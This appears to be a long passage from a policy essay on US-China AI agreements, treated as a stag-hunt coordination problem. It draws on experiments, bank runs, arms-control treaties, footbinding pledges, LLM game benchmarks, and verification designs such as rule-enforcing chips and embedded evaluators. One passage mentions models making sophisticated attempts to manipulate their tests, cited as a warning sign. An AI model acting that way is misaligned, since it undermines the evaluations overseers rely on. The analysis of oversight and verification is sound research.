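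Verification can help here even without formal penalties. Devetag and Ortmann describe experiments by Duffy and Feltovich on games in which players had no reason to lie. In these games, stating an intention helped people coordinate more than seeing a partner's past conduct did. Coordination improved further when players could also find out whether someone had lied. Inspection reports may be more useful if a party has said in advance exactly what inspectors should find.

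A party can also show what it intends by paying something first. Van Huyck and colleagues auctioned places in the median game, and another experiment charged everyone a fixed fee. Devetag and Ortmann report that coordination failure disappeared in both. Someone who pays $1 to play a game that pays between $0.70 and $1.30 must expect the group to do well, and the others can infer this from the price. In an AI agreement, an expensive step that is worth taking only if restraint follows could be similar evidence. A step that a government would take anyway, such as improving its own security, would be much weaker evidence.

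A promise can also become binding gradually. Avoyan and Ramos (2023), in *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, tested this in the weakest-link game. Each player posted a planned effort and could revise it only at random moments before a clock ran out. The plan in place at the end became the player's choice. A plan was barely binding at first but came close to a commitment near the end, when the player might not get another chance to change it. Groups earned significantly more this way than with several kinds of non-binding messages.

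Players in Deck and Nikiforakis's live view could always back out in the last few seconds, which nobody can count on doing when chances to revise come at random. Governments cannot copy random revision directly, because their choices do not become final at a fixed time. But they could begin with plans that are easy to change and make each later step harder to reverse.

### What Washington and Beijing said in 2026

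The United States and China had two high-level exchanges about AI in the autumn of 2026. After a summit in September, the US announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. These arrangements gave the two governments a way to talk but did not commit either to slowing down.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. According to Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said more specifically that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders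 agree on human control of military SI...*, noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

None of these statements is a promise to hold back AI. A government could keep people involved in every military decision and still develop AI as fast as possible. Each side could completely believe the other's statements and be no more confident that the other side would slow down.

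The statements also differ from the messages that worked in experiments, which specified an action. "Joint guardrails" doesn't specify one, so neither government could show that the other had broken its word. Bessent's version describes a commitment that a government could break, though outsiders would find it hard to check. It is also one American official's account of what both leaders had agreed.

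Each government can read the other's account, but the accounts don't match, so neither can be sure the other thinks it agreed to the same thing. The leaders may have been more precise in private, which could help the people who were in the room but would give less assurance to later governments or to other states whose restraint might be necessary.

Aumann's objection also applies here, because a government that planned to race would still have good reason to speak of guardrails and human control. It would lose little by doing so and might encourage its rival to be cautious. The published remarks included no penalty for breaking the agreement and no first step demanding enough to distinguish such a government from one that wanted restraint.

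The September arrangements could be more useful than the broader language of November. Blume and Ortmann's groups could talk before every round, and a continuing dialogue would give the two governments similar chances to clear up doubts. The incident channel could let one government ask about a suspicious event before responding, which might keep a false alarm from restarting a race.

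## Evidence from bank runs, treaties and social conventions

Depositors, governments and families have all faced choices that resemble a stag hunt, usually with much more at stake than students in a laboratory. These cases are harder to interpret than experiments because nobody set the payoffs and several things changed at once. For each case, it helps to ask whether the parties were really in a stag hunt, whether they could see what the others were doing, and what decided the outcome.

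### Runs on sound banks

A bank lends out most of the money it takes in, so it can't repay every depositor at once. If the bank is sound and everyone leaves their money in, they all get it back with interest. If many people withdraw, the bank may have to sell assets at a loss, and those who waited may lose part of their savings. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed in 1983 that both outcomes can be equilibria. Depositors in a sound bank are therefore in a stag hunt with thousands of players. This is no longer true if the bank is insolvent, because each depositor then does better to withdraw early whatever the others do.

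*Understanding Bank Runs* (Iyer and Puri, 2012) studied a run on a bank that seems to have been sound. In March 2001, a fraud brought down the largest cooperative bank in the Indian state of Gujarat. People then rushed to withdraw money from another cooperative bank in the same city, although its exposure to the failed bank was only 0.001% of its assets. This second bank had no cash machines or electronic banking, so anyone who wanted cash at once had to queue outside, where others could see them.

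Iyer and Puri obtained the bank's records of every withdrawal. They counted a depositor as a runner if, within three days, the depositor took out more than 75% of an ordinary account or cashed in any part of a fixed-term deposit. Deposit insurance covered balances up to 100,000 rupees, about $2,500. The shares in the table are calculated from the depositor numbers in their paper.

| Type of account | Runners with balances within the insured limit | Runners with balances above the limit |
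|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | 266 of 10,575 (2.5%) | 41 of 116 (35%) |
| Fixed-term deposit | 229 of 4,271 (5.4%) | 20 of 303 (6.6%) |

Deposit insurance works by raising S, the payoff for staying in while others leave. Suppose a depositor with 100 in the bank gets 105 by staying if the others stay, but only 20 if they run, while withdrawing early brings 100 either way. The critical belief is 80/85, or about 0.94. If insurance raises the 20 to 98, the critical belief falls to 2/7, or about 0.29. The insurer may never have to pay, because depositors who feel protected have little reason to run.

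In Gujarat, deposit insurance gave weaker protection than its terms suggested. Claims took a long time, and depositors could usually withdraw only 1,000 rupees while the authorities decided what to do with a failing bank. If the depositor in the example would eventually get everything back but would give up 15 to avoid the wait, the critical belief is still 0.75. The delay and the withdrawal limit may explain why insured people with larger balances ran more often than those with smaller ones.

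Depositors were less likely to run if they had held their account for longer, or if someone in their household had ever borrowed from the bank. They were more likely to run if others in their neighbourhood or social circle had done so. They may have been reacting to those withdrawals, but neighbours also hear the same rumours, so the pattern doesn't prove that seeing others withdraw caused people to run.

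The run stopped after a few days without any help from the central bank. Well over 90% of depositors had kept their money in the bank, but six months later only 10% of the runners' accounts had returned to their earlier balance. Confidence was much harder to restore than to lose, even though the bank had shown that it could pay.

A few large players can matter more than thousands of small ones. *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024) used records of payments between banks to identify 22 runs during the US banking panic of March 2023, though only two banks failed. A small number of large depositors drove the runs. The banks that suffered them tended to have weak balance sheets, but many equally weak banks had no run. A disproportionate number of the banks with runs had publicly traded shares, which Cipriani and colleagues see as evidence of coordination. When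 a share price falls, every depositor who notices knows that others can see it too, so public information can help depositors coordinate on leaving as easily as on staying.

### A test ban that works without being in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in 1996 and has still not entered into force. It can't until all 44 named states with nuclear technology ratify it. According to a July fact sheet from the CTBTO (2026), the organisation preparing to run the treaty, 188 states have signed and 179 have ratified. Nine of the 44 have not ratified: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States.

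Governments have nevertheless almost stopped nuclear testing. They carried out more than 2,000 tests in the five decades before 1996 and have tested on only ten occasions since. North Korea, the only country to have tested this century, accounts for six of those, and India and Pakistan carried out the rest in 1998.

The nuclear test ban looks fairly like a stag hunt for the established nuclear powers. They already have working designs, so none would gain much by testing alone, but each would probably want to test if its rivals did. Pakistan's tests in 1998 came about two weeks after India's. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, reported the UN disarmament chief's warning that a new test could trigger "reciprocal tests and an arms race". North Korea had no proven weapon when it began testing, and evidently preferred to test whatever others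 did. The major powers did not follow it, so a single defector did not ruin the result for everyone, which it would have done in a weakest-link game.

States can monitor each other's nuclear testing well, though they may miss small explosions. The test-ban treaty's monitoring network detects vibrations in the ground, sea and air and samples the air for radioactive traces. More than 90% of its 337 planned facilities are running, and signatories receive data within hours of a suspicious event. The network detected all six North Korean tests. It can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. The CTBTO estimates that this threshold is roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield.

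The current dispute is over a very small test, below that limit, that the United States says China carried out in June 2020. A CTBTO (2026) statement confirmed that the network had recorded two tiny seismic events 12 seconds apart on the day of the alleged test, but said the data could not establish their cause. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) firmly denied the allegation. The treaty provides for on-site inspections that might settle such a dispute, but states can request them only once it is in force.

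*The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026) recounts that President Trump has responded to suspicions about China and Russia by threatening to resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis". The testing moratorium survived North Korea's six tests, which were plain to everyone, but these unconfirmed suspicions now endanger it. Washington could learn little from North Korea's tests about what China or Russia would do, whereas an ambiguous signal from China bears directly on that question.

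Because all 44 states must ratify the treaty before it takes effect, no government risks being legally bound while an important rival remains free, but each of the 44 has a veto. The US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999, and Russia cited the American failure to ratify when it revoked its own ratification in 2023, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Each refusal has given other states an excuse and kept the strongest form of verification unavailable. In October, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported talks that might provide some access without waiting for the treaty.

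Verification does not explain the whole result. The United States had carried out over a thousand nuclear tests when it stopped in 1992, and computer models have since reduced the need for more. A government with little need for testing will hold back even if it doesn't trust other governments.

### How the Montreal Protocol made joining pay

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, set an easier condition for taking effect. It needed ratification by 11 countries that together accounted for at least two thirds of world consumption in 1986, but it did not require any particular country to ratify. It entered into force at the start of 1989, and every member of the United Nations has since joined.

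Members also agreed to restrict trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, so joining became more valuable as more countries joined. Suppose a country saves 10 by staying out but loses 1 in trade for each member. It gains by joining only if there are more than ten members. Joining is then a stag hunt, and a treaty that takes effect only with more than ten members is safe to sign, because each member is better off inside once it takes effect. Barrett, who analysed the protocol before his work on climate thresholds, considers the trade measures a main reason for its success.

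Other things besides the trade measures helped. *Environment and Statecraft* (Barrett, 2003) cites a US government estimate that the cuts would bring the United States benefits worth more than 60 times their cost, even if no other country acted. The United States, the largest consumer, therefore had reason to hold back alone, which a player in a stag hunt doesn't. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes, and from 1990 richer members paid poorer ones to switch. Since nearly all of this happened within a few years, nobody can say how much the trade measures achieved by themselves.

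The protocol has also survived a serious breach that took years to discover. Members mostly report their own production, but scientists measure the chemicals in the atmosphere. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka and colleagues, 2018) reported that emissions of a banned gas had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again. No government went back to the old chemicals in response. Secret production gave the cheaters cheap foam insulation but no lasting advantage over anyone, so the others could find out late without falling behind.

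### A missile treaty that ended

A government may leave an agreement because it has seen the other side break it, or because it no longer expects restraint to last, even though it has seen no breach. The stag hunt describes only the second kind of failure. The end of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart.

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed almost 2,700 of them by 1991, with inspectors from each side present in the other's country. The right to inspect ended in May 2001, though satellite monitoring continued, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*.

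The United States first concluded in 2014 that Russia had broken the INF Treaty by developing a banned cruise missile. An official American statement, republished in Equipo Nizkor's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty on August 2, 2019* (2019), dates the violation to the mid-2000s or earlier. If that is right, the formal finding came at least several years after the programme began. Both countries suspended the treaty in February 2019, and it lapsed that August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

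A detected breach explains much more of the American withdrawal than doubt about the future does. Washington concluded that Russia had broken the treaty but stayed in it for almost five years afterward, so the breach alone does not explain the timing. Another American argument was that the treaty put the United States at a disadvantage against China, which had never been bound by it (Congressional Research Service, 2019). That argument was about the value of mutual restraint with Russia, so even perfect proof that Russia was complying again would not have answered it.

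Russia denied the charge and made its own accusations, including that American missile-defence launchers in Europe could fire banned missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *The INF Treaty Officially Died Today* notes that the Congressional Research Service had rejected these claims. If Russian planners believed them, a loss of confidence may have contributed to their decision to build the missile, but the claims could equally have been an excuse. Inspections had ended in 2001, so neither side had a routine way to show that it was telling the truth.

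### Pledges against footbinding

For centuries, Chinese families bound their young daughters' feet so tightly that many could barely walk as adults. In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), the political scientist Gerry Mackie explained footbinding as a marriage convention. As long as other families bound their daughters' feet and men expected bound feet in a wife, a girl with natural feet had poor marriage prospects. Parents could therefore wish that nobody did it and still do it themselves. They could easily see what other families did, but they saw almost everyone following the custom.

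From the 1870s, reformers founded associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The promise about sons made the promise about daughters practical, because it gave the daughters a group of future husbands. An association needed only enough families for their children to find spouses, not the whole community, and every family that joined made it easier for the next. Mackie cites figures from a rural district south of Beijing, where the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and practically zero by 1919.

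We would expect such a sudden collapse after centuries of stability if a group moved from one equilibrium to another, but a change in payoffs can also be sudden. Bossen and Gates interviewed elderly women across rural China for *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017) and argue that footbinding kept girls sitting at home, spinning and weaving for the family. In their account, the custom ended when factory-made cloth destroyed the value of this work. Both explanations fit the timing, and Chinese governments were also campaigning against the practice by then.

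Mackie had applied the same theory to female genital cutting, and later campaigns in Africa used public declarations modelled on the pledge. Efferson, Vogt and colleagues (2015), in *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm*, tested the theory in 45 communities in Sudan. The theory predicts that nearly all the families in a community will cut their daughters or nearly none will, because families need to match their neighbours. Efferson and colleagues found instead that rates varied smoothly from one community to another, and that families that cut lived alongside many that did not.

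This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the theory, in which all families have the same critical belief and look to the same community. It is weaker evidence against versions in which some parents would stop when a tenth of their neighbours did and others only when nine tenths did. A community can then settle into a state where some families have stopped and others continue. Families may also look for spouses in networks that cross village boundaries. Efferson, Vogt and Fehr later modelled such differences and found that these can prevent a change among some families from spreading to the rest.

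The dispute is a reason not to assume that every persistent bad outcome is a stag hunt. People may keep doing something harmful because they are waiting for others to stop, or because they still think it is right or profitable, and a joint pledge helps much more in the first case.

### From students to governments and firms

Laboratory experiments can't reproduce the stakes of an AI agreement, or the people and institutions that would decide on one. The nuclear powers' long pause in testing shows that governments can hold back even when they think their security is at stake. But none of them believed that a rival's first few tests would give it a permanent lead, whereas some people believe superintelligence would.

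The limited evidence on whether expertise helps is mildly encouraging. Cooper (2006), in *Are Experienced Managers Experts at Overcoming Coordination Failure?*, put experienced managers and undergraduates in charge of imaginary firms like those in the experiments by Brandts and Cooper. The experienced managers overcame coordination failure faster. However, they were directing employees who shared an interest in recovery, and diplomats have no such authority over a rival state.

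Governments and companies also decide in groups. Feri, Irlenbusch and Sutter (2010), in *Efficiency Gains from Team-Based Coordination*, had 825 people play six coordination games, either as individuals or in teams that made one joint choice. The teams reached better equilibria much more often. But in prisoner's dilemmas, groups compete harder than individuals do, as Wildschut and colleagues (2003) found in *Beyond the Group Mind*, a review of decades of experiments. Which of the two games the parties are in may therefore matter even more when they decide as groups. However, a cabinet is less united than a laboratory team, whose members all gain from the same result.

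Unequal power may be the largest difference between an AI agreement and the experiments, most of which gave players identical payoffs. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry through international agreements, since it can regulate at home if it wants to, and that China can't accept outside access to confidential models and training. If that is right, Washington may prefer racing alone to mutual restraint, while Beijing may see verification itself as harmful. Reassurance would then not be enough, because at least one party would not be in a stag hunt. Chatham House thinks that lasting cooperation may come only after a crisis has made doing nothing more damaging.

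### When language models play

AI systems may advise governments and companies on these choices, or eventually make some of them. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 1,535 invented dilemmas about AI risks, 317 of which were stag hunts. In most tests, a model played against itself without exchanging messages.

The models reached the better outcome in an average of 57% of the stag hunts, ranging from 20% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 85% for Gemini 3 Flash and a small Qwen model. Only some seemed to respond to the difference between games. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in only 18% of the prisoner's dilemmas. Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated more often in the prisoner's dilemmas (98%) than in the stag hunts (70%), although cooperation is easier to justify in a stag hunt. Newer models have replaced all of these, and the study had no human players for comparison.

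Cobben and colleagues also changed the rules for six of the models. Across all types of game, a trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side raised the share of good outcomes by 31 percentage points, while binding contracts raised it by only 3. In games of chicken, where the worst result comes when neither side gives way, contracts and messages backfired. Models that predicted the other side would give way often did not give way themselves.

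*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people in a game about an AI race. In each round, two companies choose safe or unsafe development. Unsafe development pays more immediately and moves a company forward 1.5 steps instead of 1. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average, and the leader wins a prize of 100, or half of it in a tie. But a company that wins or ties may then lose everything. The chance of this rises with the share of rounds in which it chose unsafe development, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

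To compare this with a stag hunt, suppose a race lasts nine rounds and each company is either safe or unsafe in all of them. The payoffs and critical beliefs below follow from the rules. The last column gives the share of unsafe choices predicted by a model in which successful strategies spread through a population. That model also allows strategies that copy the opponent.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe alone | Both unsafe | Safe alone | Critical belief | Predicted unsafe choices |
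|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 | None, since unsafe is always better | 99% |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 | 0.68 | 98% |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 0.03 | 2% |

With these two strategies, the race is a stag hunt at the two higher levels of risk, and the predictions switch from racing to restraint when the critical belief falls below one half. The full game is more complicated, because a company can take a single unsafe step and win the whole prize while running only a small risk.

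The human data came from an earlier experiment by Domingos and Han, which found no clear difference in behaviour between the 60% and 90% conditions. The opponent's previous choice was the best predictor of a person's next one. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The seven models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%. Individual people varied a great deal, while most of the models kept to a few patterns.

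Such choices may not reflect much strategy. Pham and colleagues tested one small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a round had changed the race only 22% of the time. They did not test the larger models this way, and those may well have followed the game better.

The lack of variety could matter if governments relied on these systems. Two governments that consulted the same model would probably get the same advice, so their choices would be more alike, which could help or hurt. If they consulted different models, they could easily get opposite advice. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, good outcomes were 6 percentage points less common than when models played themselves, and the most cooperative models suffered most of the losses.

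## Designing an agreement that parties expect to hold

The terms of an AI agreement affect how much a government needs to trust its rivals, though the agreement cannot create that trust. In the running example (R = 9, T = 7, P = 6, S = 0), a party should hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 75% likely to do the same. Negotiators can lower that threshold by raising S, so that a party loses less if it holds back alone. They can also lower T, so that a party gains less by racing while the other holds back.

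Faster detection raises S, the payoff for holding back alone. Protecting a party left in that position also raises S, for example by guaranteeing it the right to use its rival's models. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes chips that would let one state permanently share a model with others without letting them copy it. Penalties for a breach, such as trade sanctions, lower T, the payoff for breaking the agreement while the other party holds back.

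| Change to the agreement | T | S | Critical belief with one other party | Trust needed in each of four others if all must comply | Trust needed in each of four others if any three suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Penalties | 5 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Faster detection or protection | 7 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Both | 5 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.51 |

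The last two columns are for an agreement among five parties, assuming that the other four choose independently and the payoffs stay the same. With the original payoffs, making the agreement able to survive one racer lowers the trust a party needs in each of the others from about 93% to about 76%, which is only slightly more than it needs with a single rival.

If governments behave like the students who played Dal Bó and colleagues' 16 games, penalties alone may achieve little, because they leave the critical belief above one half. The same penalties could make a large difference once detection is fast.

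Some ways of raising S also raise T. A government can recover quickly from a rival's breach if it keeps its research teams together and its chips ready, but those preparations would also help it break the agreement. If the preparations raise S to 4 and T to 8, the critical belief is 0.67 instead of 0.50.

### Who has to join

An agreement has to include every party that could spoil the result by itself. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Leicht warns that if even one major developer defects, "we still face almost as much risk". If he is right, the stricter of the two five-party columns applies to the leading developers, and a quick deal that left one of them out would give the others little reason to comply. In the draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the two most important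 states, the United States and China, would lead a coalition that restricts the scale of AI training and bans dangerous research.

An agreement that can survive one party racing requires less trust, but it may tempt each party to be the one that races. The calculation above assumes that a party racing alone gets 7. If it got 10, full compliance would no longer be an equilibrium, because each party would do better by racing while the other four held back.

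Signing early is also risky if it binds a government before its rivals have signed. A participation threshold removes most of this risk. Suppose the agreement takes effect only when all five parties have ratified it. If one refuses, the others keep racing and get 6 each, the same as if they had refused. If all ratify and comply, each gets 9. Apart from small costs such as preparing for inspections, a government can therefore expect to gain by ratifying even if it thinks success is unlikely.

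Once the agreement takes effect, however, each party faces the original choice and has to be 93% sure of each of the others. Their ratification is weak evidence of what they will do, because Aumann's objection to promises also applies to ratification. A government that plans to cheat will still ratify if T is 7, but would prefer the agreement to fail if T is 5. By reducing T from 7 to 5, a penalty of 2 therefore makes ratification more informative and also lowers the critical belief.

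If an agreement takes effect only when every party ratifies it, each party has a veto. If each of the five is 90% likely to ratify, independently of the others, there is a 59% chance that all of them will. If any four are enough, the chance is 92%, but the one left out could be China or the United States. Requiring those two and any two of the other three gives a 79% chance, and seems the best compromise if the other three matter less. The nuclear test ban treaty has not taken effect in thirty years because it requires ratification by 44 named states. The Montreal Protocol instead based its threshold on a share of world consumption of the chemicals it controls. An AI agreement could use a share of the world's advanced computing power.

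An agreement could attract more states by offering benefits to members. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the organisations overseeing the chemical weapons ban and nuclear safeguards also help members with peaceful chemistry and nuclear energy. The AI equivalent would be access to safe applications. Such access would make joining more valuable, but some of the shared technology could help a state that later leaves.

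### What to do first, and who should do it

Starting with small steps reduces what a party loses if it holds back alone, but it doesn't lower the critical belief. If every payoff in the running example is a tenth as large, the loss falls from 6 to 0.6, while the critical belief stays at 0.75. Each success also gives both sides more reason to expect another. However, small steps take time, which may be short. A party could also keep its word through many steps that require little sacrifice, then race when it reaches one that requires a lot.

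Washington and Beijing could start by sharing information. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that they tell each other about some emerging threats and about good ways to detect and reduce dangerous capabilities. They could use the official dialogue for this and, on less sensitive subjects, unofficial talks. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposes a structure that the governments would set up in phases, including consultation and review after an incident. Neither proposal would slow either country's AI development, so success would be only weak evidence that the two governments would accept a limit that did.

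For steps that require more sacrifice, one party may have to go first. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, think it may be good for the United States to regulate its own companies first and then extend the rules abroad. They expect the domestic rules to slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people who think American restraint would let China win misjudge China's capabilities. If these writers are right, S is well above zero for the United States.

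Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, is more worried about slowing down first, and warns that Washington could sacrifice its strategic advantage if China continued at full speed. The loss would depend mostly on how long Washington waited for China to follow. A country with a large lead can safely slow down for a short time, but each month that its rival doesn't slow down too makes the next month riskier.

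Lifland and Amodei also disagree about how large the first step should be. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. The United States would resume, as slowly as it safely could, only if talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A pause would be much stronger evidence of American intentions than a modest slowdown, because a government that planned to race would be unlikely to give up that much progress. It would also set the United States back further if China did not respond.

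### How quickly a breach has to come to light

Detecting a breach is only the first step in responding to it. Suppose a country that secretly resumes racing needs nine months to gain a decisive lead. Inspectors discover the breach after two months, the governments argue about the evidence for three, and the injured party takes one month to decide what to do and four to restart its own programme. The whole process takes ten months, so the response comes a month too late. If the parties had agreed beforehand to settle disputes over evidence within a month, the process would have taken at most eight.

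Permanent inspectors could shorten the first stage. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that they work beside staff in laboratories and data centres, question employees and examine the hardware. It argues that an unapproved training run would then be extremely difficult to hide. However, inspectors who can see enough to catch a breach can also learn commercial and military secrets. They also need to know where to go, so an undeclared site would remain a problem.

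The nine months needed for a decisive lead in this example could shrink while the agreement is in force, if AI's growing role in building its successors speeds up progress as Amodei fears. If the time fell to six months, the eight-month response would be too slow, even if inspectors worked as well as before. The parties would have to review their deadlines regularly, and each review would give a dissatisfied party a chance to reopen other terms.

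### What to do when the evidence is unclear

Monitoring will sometimes raise false alarms. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a party is cheating, and that monitors catch 90% of cheaters but also wrongly flag 5% of complying parties. After an alarm, the chance that the party is cheating is only about 49%. If the other side restarted its programme after every alarm, about half of those restarts would abandon a working agreement.

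If a second check that is independent and equally accurate also finds a breach, the chance that the breach is real rises to about 94%. But two checks take longer than one, and requiring both to find a breach would let 19% of cheaters escape, compared with 10% for a single check. The parties could limit the damage by responding in stages. After the first alarm, both would keep to the agreement, but the injured party could prepare to restart. It would restart only if the suspect refused or failed the second check.

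Wagman suggests another way to avoid arguments over blame. She thinks governments should negotiate when to slow AI development, instead of how fast it should go. They would agree on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, or more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests. If the signs showed danger growing faster than safeguards, specified kinds of development would slow or stop, without anyone having to prove that someone had cheated.

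This should also be easier to negotiate than a permanent limit, because governments that disagree about how near the danger is could accept the same trigger. But developers would produce much of the evidence and could lose a lot by reporting it. The trigger might also come late, when the prize for racing looks closest and the parties find it hardest to hold back.

### Coming back after a breach

If one breach ends an agreement for good, an accident or a rogue company can send everyone back to racing. Letting parties return after a breach avoids this, but knowing they can return may make them more willing to cheat.

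A suspension must therefore last long enough to outweigh the gain from cheating. Suppose the payoffs in the running example are monthly and T is 11. A party that cheats unnoticed for two months gains 2 a month, or 4 in total. During a suspension both parties race and get 6 a month instead of 9. The cheater loses 3 in a one-month suspension, which is too little to deter it, and 6 in a two-month suspension, which is more than it gained. The innocent party loses just as much, so it will be tempted to end the suspension early, and a rival that expects this will not take the threat seriously.

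The cheater may also keep what it gained. If two months of secret work produced a better model, a suspension of any length leaves the cheater ahead. Fair terms for its return would require it to delete the model, leave some of its chips idle and accept extra inspections. Its researchers would still remember what they had learned, so the other parties might demand help in catching up, even though that help would spread dangerous knowledge.

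### Better tools for checking

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers that the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, discusses how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that others can check. It presents three approaches to checking those claims as complementary: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based.

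Concrete claims would make unclear findings less likely. A promise that no training run above a certain size will take place at a named site leaves less to argue about than the "joint guardrails" of the Shenzhen talks. Collaboration between Chinese and Western researchers is also useful, because each government has to trust the methods as well as the results. But Shih and colleagues caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical arrangements need more research and testing. Singer calls the science of verification "nascent". Negotiators therefore can't yet assume that monitoring will raise S to 4.

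*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes building verification into AI chips. A secure processor on each chip could prove to outsiders what the chip had computed. It could also enforce rules, for example by blocking the training of a model above a certain size unless the model had passed safety checks.

The paper includes a simple model of when such an agreement would be stable. Continued cooperation is worth 1 to each of two states, and losing the race is worth 0, as is a catastrophe. Let *V* be the value of winning, *d* the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *w* the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins if there is no catastrophe. Neither state gains by breaking it if

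$$V(1-d)w < 1.$$

With *V* at 1.5 and *d* at 10%, this holds as long as *w* is below about 0.74. According to the paper, chip-based verification could plausibly be fast enough to keep *w* below that level.

A state also has to believe that its rival won't break the agreement first. If each would have an even chance in a race that both started together, these numbers give a critical belief of

$$p^* = \frac{1.35\,(w-0.5)}{0.325}.$$

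At *w* = 0.70 the agreement is stable by the paper's test, but each state needs to be 83% sure that the other will hold back, compared with only 42% at *w* = 0.60. Restraint becomes risk-dominant when *w* is below about 0.62, so detection has to be much faster than the stability test requires.

Chips that enforce rules could also help assure states about each other's future conduct, which ordinary inspection leaves uncertain. A state could not suddenly abandon the rules, because changing them would require other states' signatures. It could still leave the agreement by making chips without the secure processor, but this would take time and give the others a chance to react. However, a state that secretly bypassed the rules might gain a longer lead than it would if the chips only verified compliance, because its rivals' chips would still be restricted. With chips that only verify, rivals can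 respond as soon as they detect a breach.

Voting rules are another difficulty. If every major state must approve each update, the state most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules can be. If a large majority is enough, the others could combine against one state, for instance by slowing down a type of chip that mainly that state uses. The paper predicts that major states will insist on a veto for this reason. It also suggests that each set of rules should expire, so that nobody can keep using an outdated one. A chip would then lock itself unless it received an update or an extension in time. But a state that had found a way around the rules could refuse to sign any update or extension and wait for its rivals' chips to stop. Letting a majority extend the old rules would prevent one state from doing this alone, but among three states, any two could still do it to the third.

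Hardware would not end disputes over evidence either. A government could claim to have lost a shipment of chips that it had sent to a secret data centre. Chips that needed a regular licence to keep working would help, because the government could prove its good faith by letting the licences on the missing chips expire. This would require chips that developers have not yet built to the necessary standard, and some control over the many ordinary chips already in use.

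### Amodei's evaluators and speed limit

Amodei's embedded evaluators are a good small first step because a company can admit them on its own. Anthropic has begun working with them, and Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence supports similar steps across the industry. Evaluators with roughly an employee's access could notice a forbidden project much sooner than an inspector who visits twice a year.

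Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that evaluators at an AI company would stay independent. Banks accept resident supervisors because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators might depend on the industry's funders for a competitive salary, or they might earn much less than the people around them and start applying for jobs at the company. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, an energy company whose accounts it audited before Enron collapsed in a fraud scandal. Amodei's second essay proposes making evaluators a legal requirement, but this answers only part of the objection unless somebody other than the company pays them and decides whether they stay.

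Evaluators also do little for trust between states. Wagman points out that they solve the problem "inside the lab, not between strategic rivals". Beijing has no obvious reason to rely on evaluators an American company has let in, and Washington would have the same doubts about those in Chinese companies. Joint teams might convince both governments, but each would have to let its rival's experts see some of its most valuable secrets.

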